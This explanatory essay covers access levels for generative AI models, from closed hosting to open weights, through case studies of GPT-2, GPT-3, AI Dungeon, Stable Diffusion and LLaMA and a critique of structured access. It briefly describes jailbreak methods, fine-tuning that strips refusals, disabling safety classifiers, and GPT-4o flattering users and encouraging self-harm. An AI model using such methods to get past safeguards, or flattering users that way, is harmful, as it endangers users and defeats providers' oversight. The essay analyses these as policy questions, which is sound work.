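# Access levels for generative AI models: open weights, limited APIs and the cost of safety guardrails

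## Levels of access to a generative model

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, audio or other content in response to a request. What it can do depends on its weights, the numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve its output. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with the files and powerful enough hardware can run the model. After training, the developer can keep the model to itself, let people use it while the files stay on the developer's servers, or publish the files.

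Hosted access means using a model on servers that the provider controls. Most people use an app or a web page with a text box. Programmers more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive its outputs. Either way, the provider can read each request and decline to answer it. With open weights, which anyone may download, the model runs on the user's own machine or a rented one, without the developer's involvement. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of their developers publish the weights but keep back the training code and data.

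### The six levels

Public argument about release tends to run between "open" and "closed". Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the pair with six levels, which she drew from systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022. (Irene Solaiman works for Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, and the company funded the paper.) Going down her scale, users can do more, and developers can see and undo less:

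| Level | What the user can do | What the developer can see | What the developer can still change or withdraw | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or look at selected samples | All use, since all of it is internal | Everything | Google's Imagen |
| Staged | Whatever the current stage allows | Use during hosted stages, and research done between stages | Later stages, but not files already out | GPT-2 in 2019 |
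| Hosted | Type requests into an app and read the outputs | Requests, outputs and accounts | The model, its filters, any user's access | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| API | Send requests from other software, sometimes fine-tune | Requests, outputs and accounts | The model, its filters, rate limits, any customer's access | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run, study, alter and copy the model | Download counts, little about use | Its own download page and future versions | Meta's OPT-175B |
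| Fully open | All of that, and inspect or reuse the training data and code | Download counts, little about use | Its own download page and future versions | GPT-J, BLOOM |

Some APIs offer fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. A customer might use it to adapt a model to legal drafting or to a minority language. Fine-tuning also makes API access more like having a downloaded copy of the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several published attacks on models' safeguards used fine-tuning APIs.

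Bengio and colleagues use a newer scale of seven levels, in which fine-tuning through an API is a separate level. Their scale has no staged level, which seems right because staging is a schedule for moving between levels. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, for instance, began as a hosted app and gained an API seven months later. The newer scale also separates open models by licence. Solaiman classes BLOOM, a multilingual language model that more than 1,000 researchers built in public, as fully open, but Bengio and colleagues put it one level lower, among models whose licences restrict their use.

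A few technical designs fall between hosting a model and releasing it for download. A developer can put some layers of a model on the user's device and keep the rest on a server, or it can release encrypted weights that need encrypted inputs, which only the developer can produce. According to Casper and colleagues, the split design adds delay because the device and server have to exchange data throughout each answer, and researchers do not yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers. Encryption is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, while large language models have hundreds of billions.

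### Who gets in

A developer decides both how to provide access to a model and who can have it, though discussions of "restricted" models often treat these as one decision. The developer can offer an app, an API or a download, and can offer any of these to the public or only to selected people. Solaiman calls this selection gating, and its purpose is to keep out high-risk or out-of-scope uses. Some gates are coarse, such as a minimum age or a list of permitted countries, while others involve checking each applicant.

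Gating gives a developer more control over hosted access than over downloads, because the developer can revoke hosted access at any time. Solaiman considers gating a download unreliable because researchers share things within their own circles. An approved user can lend a password, share a screen or send the files to someone else, and the developer cannot fully monitor any of this. She still thinks gating is worthwhile as a barrier. In practice, the barrier is often low. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, describes gates that grant access as soon as the user agrees to share a username and email address with the model's author, though some authors ask for more information or agreement to terms.

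Terms of use are hard to enforce once the files are out, because somebody has to discover the breach and then pay for legal action. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which military users allegedly adopted although the licence prohibited it. The same work proposes that developers restrict downloads of frontier models above defined safety thresholds to credentialed researchers. This is far stricter than requiring an email address, but one approved user could still defeat it by passing the files on, a problem Solaiman described three years earlier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulating bodies, rather than developers, run tiers of access based on the user's purpose.

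### Why nobody can recall a download

A developer can delete a model's files from its own site, and hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete them from theirs. Bengio and colleagues regard such removals as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Removal does little to stop a determined person, who can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one without users having to do anything. Later that year OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If evaluators found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected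 version, but everyone who had the old one would have to choose to install it.

The developer also cannot enforce safeguards once a user has the weights. A filter that runs alongside the model is separate software, so the user can leave it out. Refusals trained into the model are part of the weights, but further training can remove them. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences against this withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outside teams test them. Even if a defence withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome it.

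Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seems more durable than adding defences after training, because the model never learns the material. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times more effective than those defences against hostile fine-tuning. But Casper and colleagues describe a model that had learned nothing about biological threats and still answered questions about them well when given a textbook or scientific paper.

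Model weights stay private only as long as the developer's security holds. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days into its staged release.

### Guardrails on a hosted model

A guardrail is any measure that stops or limits harmful use, and a host can combine several. The innermost is trained refusal. Developers have people rate a model's outputs and train it towards the highly rated ones, which teaches it, among other things, to decline harmful requests. They also train it on examples of attacks, mostly jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its guardrails. Bengio and colleagues give as examples a request in Morse code, a request in a language that is scarce in the training data, and a harmful task split into innocent-looking questions across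 several conversations. Many leading models now resist most of these, but attackers keep finding new ones, and one project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks from volunteers and other contributors.

The host can place a safety classifier around the model. This is a separate automated system that checks whether a request or an answer falls in a forbidden category. It can stop a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. Classifiers need extra computing power, and they make mistakes. They miss some harmful requests and produce false positives, which are harmless requests that they block. Setting a classifier to catch more harmful requests generally produces more false positives too.

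Somebody also has to decide which categories to forbid. Solaiman warns that a filter on socially sensitive topics can block all content about an identity group, and that a filter for sexual images may fail to distinguish them from other nudity. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) also observe that refusals and false positives can put users off a model or its provider.

Rate limits cap how much one user can generate. A common method is the token bucket, in which each user has an allowance that every request draws from and that refills on a fixed schedule. Rate limits can't prevent a single dangerous answer, but they slow down anyone who needs harmful output in bulk. The host can raise the limit for customers whose applications it has cleared as safe.

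User accounts let the host log each user's requests and look for patterns across them. This is probably the best defense against jailbreaks that spread a task over several conversations, since no single question reveals the purpose. If the host finds signs of misuse, it can ban the user. Solaiman and colleagues cite a case from early 2025, when OpenAI shut down a sentry gun that ran on ChatGPT. The drawbacks of monitoring are that customers may be sending private or proprietary material, and that bans can fall on researchers who probe a model to make it safer.

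Safety measures around a model, such as moderation and logging, do not require closed weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) treats safety measures as an attribute of the whole system around a model. A company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model can add moderation and logging, but a user who wants to avoid them can download the same model and run it elsewhere.

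### Release and usable access

The 2023 gradient ranks models by what the developer has made available. Two years later, Solaiman and colleagues argued that this ranking leaves out whether people can use what is available, and they split usable access into three parts. Resourcing covers hardware and running costs. Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs, documentation and the skill a user needs. Utility covers whether the system does what a given person wants, for instance in their language or with images as well as text.

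In early 2025, a person with no technical training could download a strong language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it required expensive hardware. Its 405 billion weights fill 405 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits (one byte) each. An Nvidia H100, a chip for data centres, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000. Solaiman and colleagues put the minimum at eight of these chips, or $200,000 without the servers to house them. Running the chips continuously would add about $8,700 a year in electricity at average US prices. At the model's original precision of 16 bits, the weights take up 810 gigabytes, and room for the longest inputs brings the total to 12 chips and $300,000. Renting eight chips at $8.25 an hour each cost $1,584 a day. These figures are rough, and hardware prices change quickly. The novice would also have to set up the software.

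To use ChatGPT, the same person opened a web page and typed. OpenAI keeps the weights of the models behind it and pays for the hardware. GPT-4 was also more useful to many people, since it had 27 listed languages to Llama's eight and accepted images. Most of ChatGPT's advantage comes from hosting, and very little from closed weights. Other companies offered Llama 3.1 405B through APIs from about $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and Meta ran a chat page for users in the United States. On those services, an open-weight model was about as easy to use as ChatGPT, and the host could again monitor and block use.

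Ease of use helps malicious users too. In a May 2025 talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) pointed out that a man who blew up a Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT to work on his plan. She attributed this to how easy the service is for a non-technical person to use. A closed chatbot with many users can therefore carry risks that a large, costly open-weight model does not, though the cost deters researchers as well as some attackers.

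Relying on that cost as a guardrail would be unwise. By early 2025, a small version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, with 8 billion weights, could run on a personal computer, and Microsoft's phi-3-mini could run on a phone with benchmark results comparable to GPT-3.5's. The need for skill can disappear even faster, because one capable programmer can build an interface for everyone else. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of deepfake apps, which add a simple interface to image models. People have used these apps to make sexual images of others without their consent, in some cases by and of minors.

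## From GPT-2 to GPT-3: OpenAI's move from downloads to an API

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, an AI lab in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and said it would not release the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. Given an opening passage, it could continue in a similar style for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of the model's attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but it could do poorly on technical ones and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

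Even so, OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam, phishing messages and faked social media posts. People could already do all of this, but a model like GPT-2 might make it cheaper. So OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data, and published only a small version with 124 million weights (first reported as 117 million). It expected some researchers to be able to reproduce the full model anyway, but thought that withholding it would keep that group small at first and give everyone else time to discuss what such models might do. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right.

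### Four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 became the best-known example of staged release, in which a developer releases a model in steps and studies harm in between. OpenAI doesn't seem to have planned a staged release in February, when it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review dates the policy change to May, and Synced (2019), an AI news site, reported the last step on 5 November.

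| Date in 2019 | Weights | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | Early findings, and a legal agreement for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | The code, and a model for detecting GPT-2's outputs |

From May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions privately with research partners. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* names four partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection.

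The Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the samples to imitate a disinformation operation, so the figure describes GPT-2 with a human editor. A later Cornell survey compared model sizes on a ten-point scale of credibility. The version with 355 million weights scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72, and the full model 6.91. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI cited the small final gap as a reason to publish the full model, since it would add little to what people could already download. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but OpenAI had itself published the model it was comparing against. A developer that compares each model only with its own last release can publish a long series of slightly more capable models without ever assessing the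 total increase.

Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and got models that wrote propaganda for each ideology. This showed what an extremist group could do, though not that any group had done it. Detection was a weak defence. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. The gap matters because most text online is harmless, and a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts.

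By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI could not monitor how people used the files they downloaded, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. GPT-2 may also have been too erratic to be worth misusing. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as such models grew more reliable.

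It is hard to say whether the delay achieved much. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a full-size copy. Hugging Face decided against releasing a large conversational model of its own, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest versions of a similar system, Grover. So a voluntary norm of withholding large models held for half a year among some of the groups able to break it. Others released larger models before November, and OpenAI said it was completing its staged release partly to give later developers a full test case.

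### The argument over withholding GPT-2

Two essays in *The Gradient*, an online magazine about AI, took opposite sides on whether OpenAI should release its full language model. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* accepted that misuse was a real concern but disagreed with the decision to withhold the model. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* addressed a common comparison with Photoshop, which also lets people make fakes. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

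The digital rights group EFF objected to how OpenAI had handled early access. A few journalists had tried the full model before the announcement, but the public and most researchers had not. The articles that followed had titles such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse", and outsiders could not check them against the model. EFF also pointed out that most recent work of this quality had been fully open.

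Partner research has a related weakness, since the developer chooses the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release. Auditors might otherwise worry that they would lose access to the next model if they published unflattering results.

### Why GPT-3 stayed on OpenAI's servers

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI began offering it through an API, and it never published the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice:

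- **Revenue.** Customers' fees would help pay for research, safety and policy work.
- **Size.** The models were so expensive to run, and took so much expertise, that a download would mainly have helped large companies. Through an API, small businesses could use them too.
- **Misuse.** OpenAI could respond to harmful applications by changing or ending access.

Only the misuse reason is directly about safety. In the revenue reason, safety is one of several things the money would fund, and a company could say this of almost any product. The size reason is about who benefits. It is a good argument for offering an API but a poor one for withholding the weights, because a developer can offer an API and also release the weights. Other firms can then host the model for small customers, as they later did with Llama 3.1.

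The misuse reason follows from what OpenAI had said about GPT-2, when its main worry was malicious use that nobody could stop after the model's release. But all three reasons favoured the same decision, so we can't tell from it which mattered most. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI also gave Microsoft, a major investor, an exclusive licence to the technology, which fits the commercial reason better than the safety one. When OpenAI later described the move to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, it quoted the revenue and misuse reasons together.

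### The first access layer

In 2020, developers had to fill in a form to request access to GPT-3. Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API* describes how applicants gave their background and reasons, then joined a waitlist of tens of thousands, from which OpenAI admitted those it approved in batches. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the private beta would be free for two months. Academics could apply through a separate programme, which also drew tens of thousands of applications and prioritised research on fairness and representation.

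Once approved, a developer could experiment with the model while OpenAI monitored their use. Releasing an application to the public required a second approval, which OpenAI called a production review. OpenAI asked what the application did, who would use it, how risky it was and what the developer planned to do about misuse. It paid particular attention to how open-ended the application was, because a tool that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt was the easiest to misuse. A developer could make approval more likely by restricting the topics, limiting the length of inputs and outputs, filtering the results or having a person check them.

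The rules on use also applied after launch. OpenAI would end access for harassment, deception, radicalisation, spam or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). It would also cut off applications whose own guardrails were too weak, so customers had to do and pay for part of the safety work.

According to Wired, OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content. It also set quotas on the number of tokens a customer could use, and rate limits to slow spam and misleading content. Customers liked the rate limits because the limits kept their bills under control.

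On 18 November 2021 OpenAI ended the waitlist, allowing any developer in a supported country to sign up and start at once. By then the model had been running in more than 300 applications since at least March, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely, a free content filter, and more experience monitoring use. OpenAI continued to review applications built on the model but no longer screened developers before they could experiment with it.

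The announcement gave no error rates for the filter, so outsiders had to trust OpenAI's account of its progress, even though the company had a commercial interest in gaining customers. The new content rules banned adult content altogether because OpenAI's system could not reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material. OpenAI said it would allow more as the filter improved.

### The misuse OpenAI expected and the misuse it found

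OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, meaning covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It had also expected people to write malware with Codex, a version of GPT-3 for programming. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

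One of OpenAI's early guardrails was a cap on the length of GPT-3's outputs, which it chose because people in past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. In a pilot study, the caps had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be more dangerous. It also admitted that it had been slow to act on misuse that its written policies did not clearly cover.

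These are OpenAI's own findings, without figures for each type of misuse, and they cover only what its systems caught. A careful influence operation would presumably be harder to spot than an advertisement for a fake cure, so the mix of cases may depend as much on what OpenAI could detect as on how people misused the API. Still, OpenAI learned far more about misuse from two years of the API than from nine months of GPT-2 downloads, and with the API it could revise a guardrail that did not work.

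### AI Dungeon

The early API's most public failure involved AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from Latitude, a 20-person Utah startup. The player types an action and the model writes what happens next. Latitude launched the game in December 2019 on GPT-2, which anyone could download, and moved to GPT-3 in July 2020. Few applications are more open-ended, yet Wired reports that OpenAI did not require some customers, including Latitude, to use its filters.

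In the spring of 2021 it emerged that some AI Dungeon players were generating sexual stories involving children. OpenAI and Latitude, the game's developer, gave different accounts of who raised the problem. OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system had found the stories and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says that it noticed players publishing such stories and approached OpenAI. OpenAI could cut off the game's model, and Latitude had to act fast. It built its own filters rather than adopt OpenAI's, which would have blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games.

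Latitude switched the filter on in late April without telling players, who soon found that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" could set it off. One player said in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* that a character could no longer hug her children goodbye before work. Other players posted examples of stories that the filter should have caught but missed. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the system as a blocklist of forbidden terms, which would explain how "8-year-old" could trigger it even when the phrase described a laptop.

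Latitude also let the software ban players automatically, sometimes wrongly. In some cases the model had written the offending passage itself. Players found unsafe material in the text Latitude had used for fine-tuning, and Latitude later concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had learned from such material too.

Latitude's staff reviewed flagged text, including private stories, and might read a player's other stories if a flag looked correct. Many players had used the game to write sexual fiction about adults that they never meant to share. One told Vice that they used it to work through being sexually abused as a child. A filter like this is difficult to run without such reviews because someone has to check whether its flags are correct, and a less accurate filter sends more innocent text to the reviewers.

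People outside Latitude also read players' stories. In May 2021, about 100 excerpts appeared on 4chan, an anonymous forum. According to AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, OpenAI had hired a firm to label examples of sexual text involving children, that firm used another company, Taskup, and one of Taskup's workers posted the excerpts. Latitude says it neither knew that OpenAI had shared the stories nor gave permission.

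The game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reported three weeks after the filter began. Within days, over 6,000 people had joined the chat server of NovelAI, a planned rival that used the open-weight model GPT-Neo. Most of them were probably annoyed rather than malicious, but the filter had given both kinds of user a reason to move to a model that OpenAI could not monitor.

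In August 2021 Latitude stopped the manual reviews and reached a new agreement with OpenAI. When a request triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send it to one of Latitude's own models and the story would continue, though more slowly. This was an early fallback, in which a flagged request goes to a less capable model instead of being refused. Each false positive now disrupted the player much less, but Latitude had to run a second set of models. The company later changed its main supplier.

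### Two downloads that leaked

Other developers tried to keep some control over a download by choosing who received it. In August 2022, Stability AI announced the first stage of release for its image generator Stable Diffusion, which gave the weights only to approved researchers. 80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code* reported that the team meant this as a precaution against misuse. According to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), just over a thousand researchers received the code.

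The weights leaked before the public release. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that 4chan users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the leaked model. Stability AI had included a safety classifier in its package, but users could turn it off, as the French AI news site ActuIA pointed out. They also needed little equipment, since the model ran on a graphics card with 10 gigabytes of memory. Stability AI published the weights for everyone on 22 August, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022). The leak therefore ended the restrictions only a short time early, but researchers were supposed to use that time to look for problems.

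Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 without setting a date for a public release. It considered researchers' applications case by case and licensed the weights for non-commercial research. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, and people began copying them from one another. Meta's licence still forbade commercial use, but the company no longer knew who had the model. That July, it released the next version, Llama 2, for public download and allowed most commercial uses.

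Stability AI wanted to delay general access by a few weeks and Meta wanted to restrict it indefinitely, but both relied on every recipient keeping the files private, which becomes less likely with each added recipient. Suppose each of 1,000 recipients has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the files on, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. With four recipients, it is 0.4%. OpenAI had shared the largest GPT-2 with only a handful of partner institutions, which may be why the files stayed private for months.

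## The argument for structured access

OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-3 became the main example in a general proposal about how to deploy AI safely. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that developers should let people use a model without giving them what they would need to alter or rebuild it. (Toby Shevlane was then at the University of Oxford.)

Earlier debate about release was mostly about which information a developer should publish and which it should withhold. Shevlane thinks this overlooks that a model is a tool as well as a piece of information. People can inspect and copy the weights as files, but they can also run them on a suitable computer to generate text such as essays. A developer can let people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the files.

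Publishing only some of the information is a poor way to control use. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT gave offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, including its offensive replies, while everyone else could not use it at all. Shevlane sees a similar fault in OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news.

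Structured access combines two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. To prevent medical diagnosis, for instance, a developer could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want the model for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from getting around those limits by retraining the model or making their own version. Laboratories that print DNA to order similarly screen orders to prevent people from using the service to make a weapon.

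### Five premises and how to test them

Shevlane does not set out his case as a formal argument, but it depends on five claims about the model in question:

1. The provider can observe harmful use.
2. The provider can stop it.
3. Users cannot remove the limits, whether by altering the model, stealing it or building a copy.
4. No equally capable model is freely available.
5. The benefits outweigh the cost of building and running the access layer.

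He argues at length that hosting gives the provider control, but says much less about free alternatives and cost. Whether each of the five claims is true can depend on the model, and can change for the same model after a year.

Cases of misuse that a provider found through its own monitoring, ideally before anyone was hurt, would support premise 1. OpenAI's account of hundreds of bad actors on GPT-3 is some support, though it covers only those OpenAI caught. A better test would be for outsiders to misuse the service with the provider's agreement and record how often the provider catches them. Cases that police or victims discovered first would count against the premise.

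Some misuse looks innocent in the logs. A request for ten friendly product reviews reads the same whether it comes from a shop preparing a demonstration or from a fraudster. Commenters on *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a blog summary of the proposal, pointed out that thorough monitoring could be labour-intensive and that people with prohibited purposes have a reason to hide them. According to one reply, software could do much of the monitoring, although requests and outputs don't always reveal enough.

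Evidence for premise 2 would include guardrails that survive attacks by skilled outsiders and bans that keep people out. Universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden questions, would count against it, as would banned users who return under new names. The value of a ban also depends on how many requests the harm requires. Closing a spammer's account does some good because the spammer needs the model every day, but someone who wants one set of instructions for making a poison may have them before anybody reads the log.

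Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* presents the ability to withdraw a model as a partial answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects become irreversible by the time they are apparent. A provider that discovers a harmful use can narrow the model's scope or take it offline. But it can't recall the answers it has already sent, so the guardrails have to work the first time for harms that need only one answer.

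Premise 3 fails if someone steals the weights, retrains the hosted model to drop its refusals, or reproduces its abilities elsewhere. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites research in which a team removed GPT-4's safety training through a fine-tuning API, without having the weights. Retraining attacks are therefore possible on hosted models, although the provider may notice them and close the account. Reproduction is harder to police because a developer can train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, a method called distillation, and ordinary customers receive those outputs in normal use. Shevlane suggests quotas on requests. Failed attempts at theft, retraining and distillation by determined attackers would support premise 3, but an absence of known attempts proves little.

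If an equally capable model is free to download, limits on the hosted one mainly inconvenience honest users. Testing premise 4 requires giving both models the harmful task itself, because models with similar overall scores can differ greatly at a specific task, such as finding flaws in software. The result will soon be out of date. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. If that estimate is right, structured access delays general availability, and the value of the delay depends on what people do to prepare.

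Premise 5 is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe the harm that a blocked request would have caused. The computing power and staff that guardrails require, and the harmless requests they refuse, are easier to measure, but Shevlane gives no figures for them. The premise would gain support if outside testers found a model dangerous without its guardrails, and those guardrails were cheap and rarely blocked honest users. Guardrails that drove users to a model nobody monitors, as happened with AI Dungeon, would undermine it. The result also depends on the alternative to hosting. Users have less freedom with a hosted model than with a downloaded one, but they get nearly all of the model's benefits, which they would not get if it were kept secret.

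### What Shevlane concedes

Some systems have to run on the user's own hardware. A self-driving car, for example, cannot count on a good internet connection, so its software must be on board. Shevlane calls structured access for such systems "an uphill struggle", because the developer cannot watch how people use the software and has few ways to enforce rules. The developer can issue licence keys that expire, or hide the model's structure. Another technique adds weights that don't affect the model's performance unless someone alters them, which makes performance collapse. Shevlane considers these measures less secure than hosting the model, and the poor results of later defences against fine-tuning suggest he was right.

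Hosting also requires servers and staff, which smaller developers and many university labs may not be able to afford. Shevlane proposes a shared platform, similar to GitHub, that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities. This would spread the cost, but a single body would then decide access for a large part of the field.

Shevlane described structured access as "in its infancy" and left two other problems open. First, providers have to monitor users without destroying their privacy. He pointed to privacy-preserving methods but did not show that they would detect misuse as well as ordinary logs do. Second, researchers need to look inside models, and nobody knew how much a developer could show them without revealing enough to make a copy.

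### Who sets the rules

Under structured access, the company that owns the model decides who may use it and for what. Critics have objected to this from the start. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a 2023 essay from the AI teaching group fast.ai, makes the most alarming version of the objection. It argues that restrictions would leave the most powerful technology to groups rich enough to train their own models or unscrupulous enough to steal them. Such groups could become more powerful than any state, and large imbalances of power have led to violence and subjugation in the past.

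The Stimson Center, a think tank, made a less sweeping version of the argument in June 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had limited a model called Mythos to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but it worries about the precedent. A few companies and US agencies would get used to deciding who benefits from AI, and less scrupulous companies could later use the same powers. The center would prefer to focus on repairing vulnerable software, which also helps against models that no American company controls.

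Even a well-meaning company may also be badly placed to make these decisions. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) grants that the provider knows most about a model's abilities and testing, but points out that it doesn't know the full context in which people act on the model's output. A hospital's staff, for example, know things about their patients and procedures that an AI company cannot learn from request logs.

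Shevlane anticipates the objection and gives two replies. The first is that the company need not have the final say. Governments already ban shops from selling alcohol to children, and they could similarly regulate which capabilities AI companies offer and to whom. Independent bodies could set the standards instead, and the law could require companies to give outside researchers access.

His other reply is that publishing the weights spreads power less than people assume. Someone who downloads a model can use it as they like, but has no say over how anyone else uses it. He borrows this distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, and concludes that "democratising" AI can mean two conflicting things, either that many people can use it or that people can decide together how it is used. A technology that everyone can have also doesn't always help the weak most. Handcuffs are easy to buy,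 but they mainly help the police, who have the legal right to use them. Employees can't use a worker-surveillance system to monitor their boss. A provider could even use structured access to refuse a government that wanted AI for political repression.

These are good points, but they overlook that a person with their own copy of a model can't lose access because a company changes its rules, goes bankrupt or obeys a government order. Hohfeld had a separate term for this, an immunity, and the critics fear losing it. The handcuffs analogy also suits surveillance software better than it suits a general language model, which a small firm or a university can use without any legal authority. So open weights do limit any one company's control over the people who use AI, though they don't give the public control over the technology.

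The proposal for outside rule-setting is stronger, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* develops a version of it. Regulators would sort AI systems into three tiers, for learning, for research and development, and for work with the most capable, or frontier, systems. Each system would get separate ratings for its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier, so a developer could not get a powerful autonomous agent into the learning tier by calling it a teaching aid. Anyone could download learning-tier systems anonymously. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, and the provider would record their use.

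The proposal considers letting developers or legislators assign the tiers but favors independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes. It also calls for an international standards body to publish the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. It presents structured access as the developers' choice, which is a little unfair to Shevlane, who had already suggested giving that choice to governments or independent bodies. It adds a procedure, but it sets no numerical thresholds of its own and relies on tests of dangerous capabilities that are still immature.

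Regulators would have no products to sell, but they would still be restricting the best models to fewer people, as the proposal admits, and a government can have its own interests in doing so. Leicht, in *cut off*, describes the US government coming to see restricted access as good for national interest and security, and toying with making it a general rule. *Position Paper* (2024) warns that too much restriction could centralise power, too much openness could spread danger, and either mistake may be hard to undo.

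### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-3 was partly commercial, and companies sometimes cite both safety and commercial reasons. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, data and training method because of "both the competitive landscape and safety implications" (quoted in Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more for either model.

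Structured access can be justified even when the company profits from it, if hosting the model prevents serious harm without excessive drawbacks. The profit motive still matters because outsiders often have to rely on the company's own account of how serious the harm is, and a company that profits from a restriction is a poor judge of whether to keep it.

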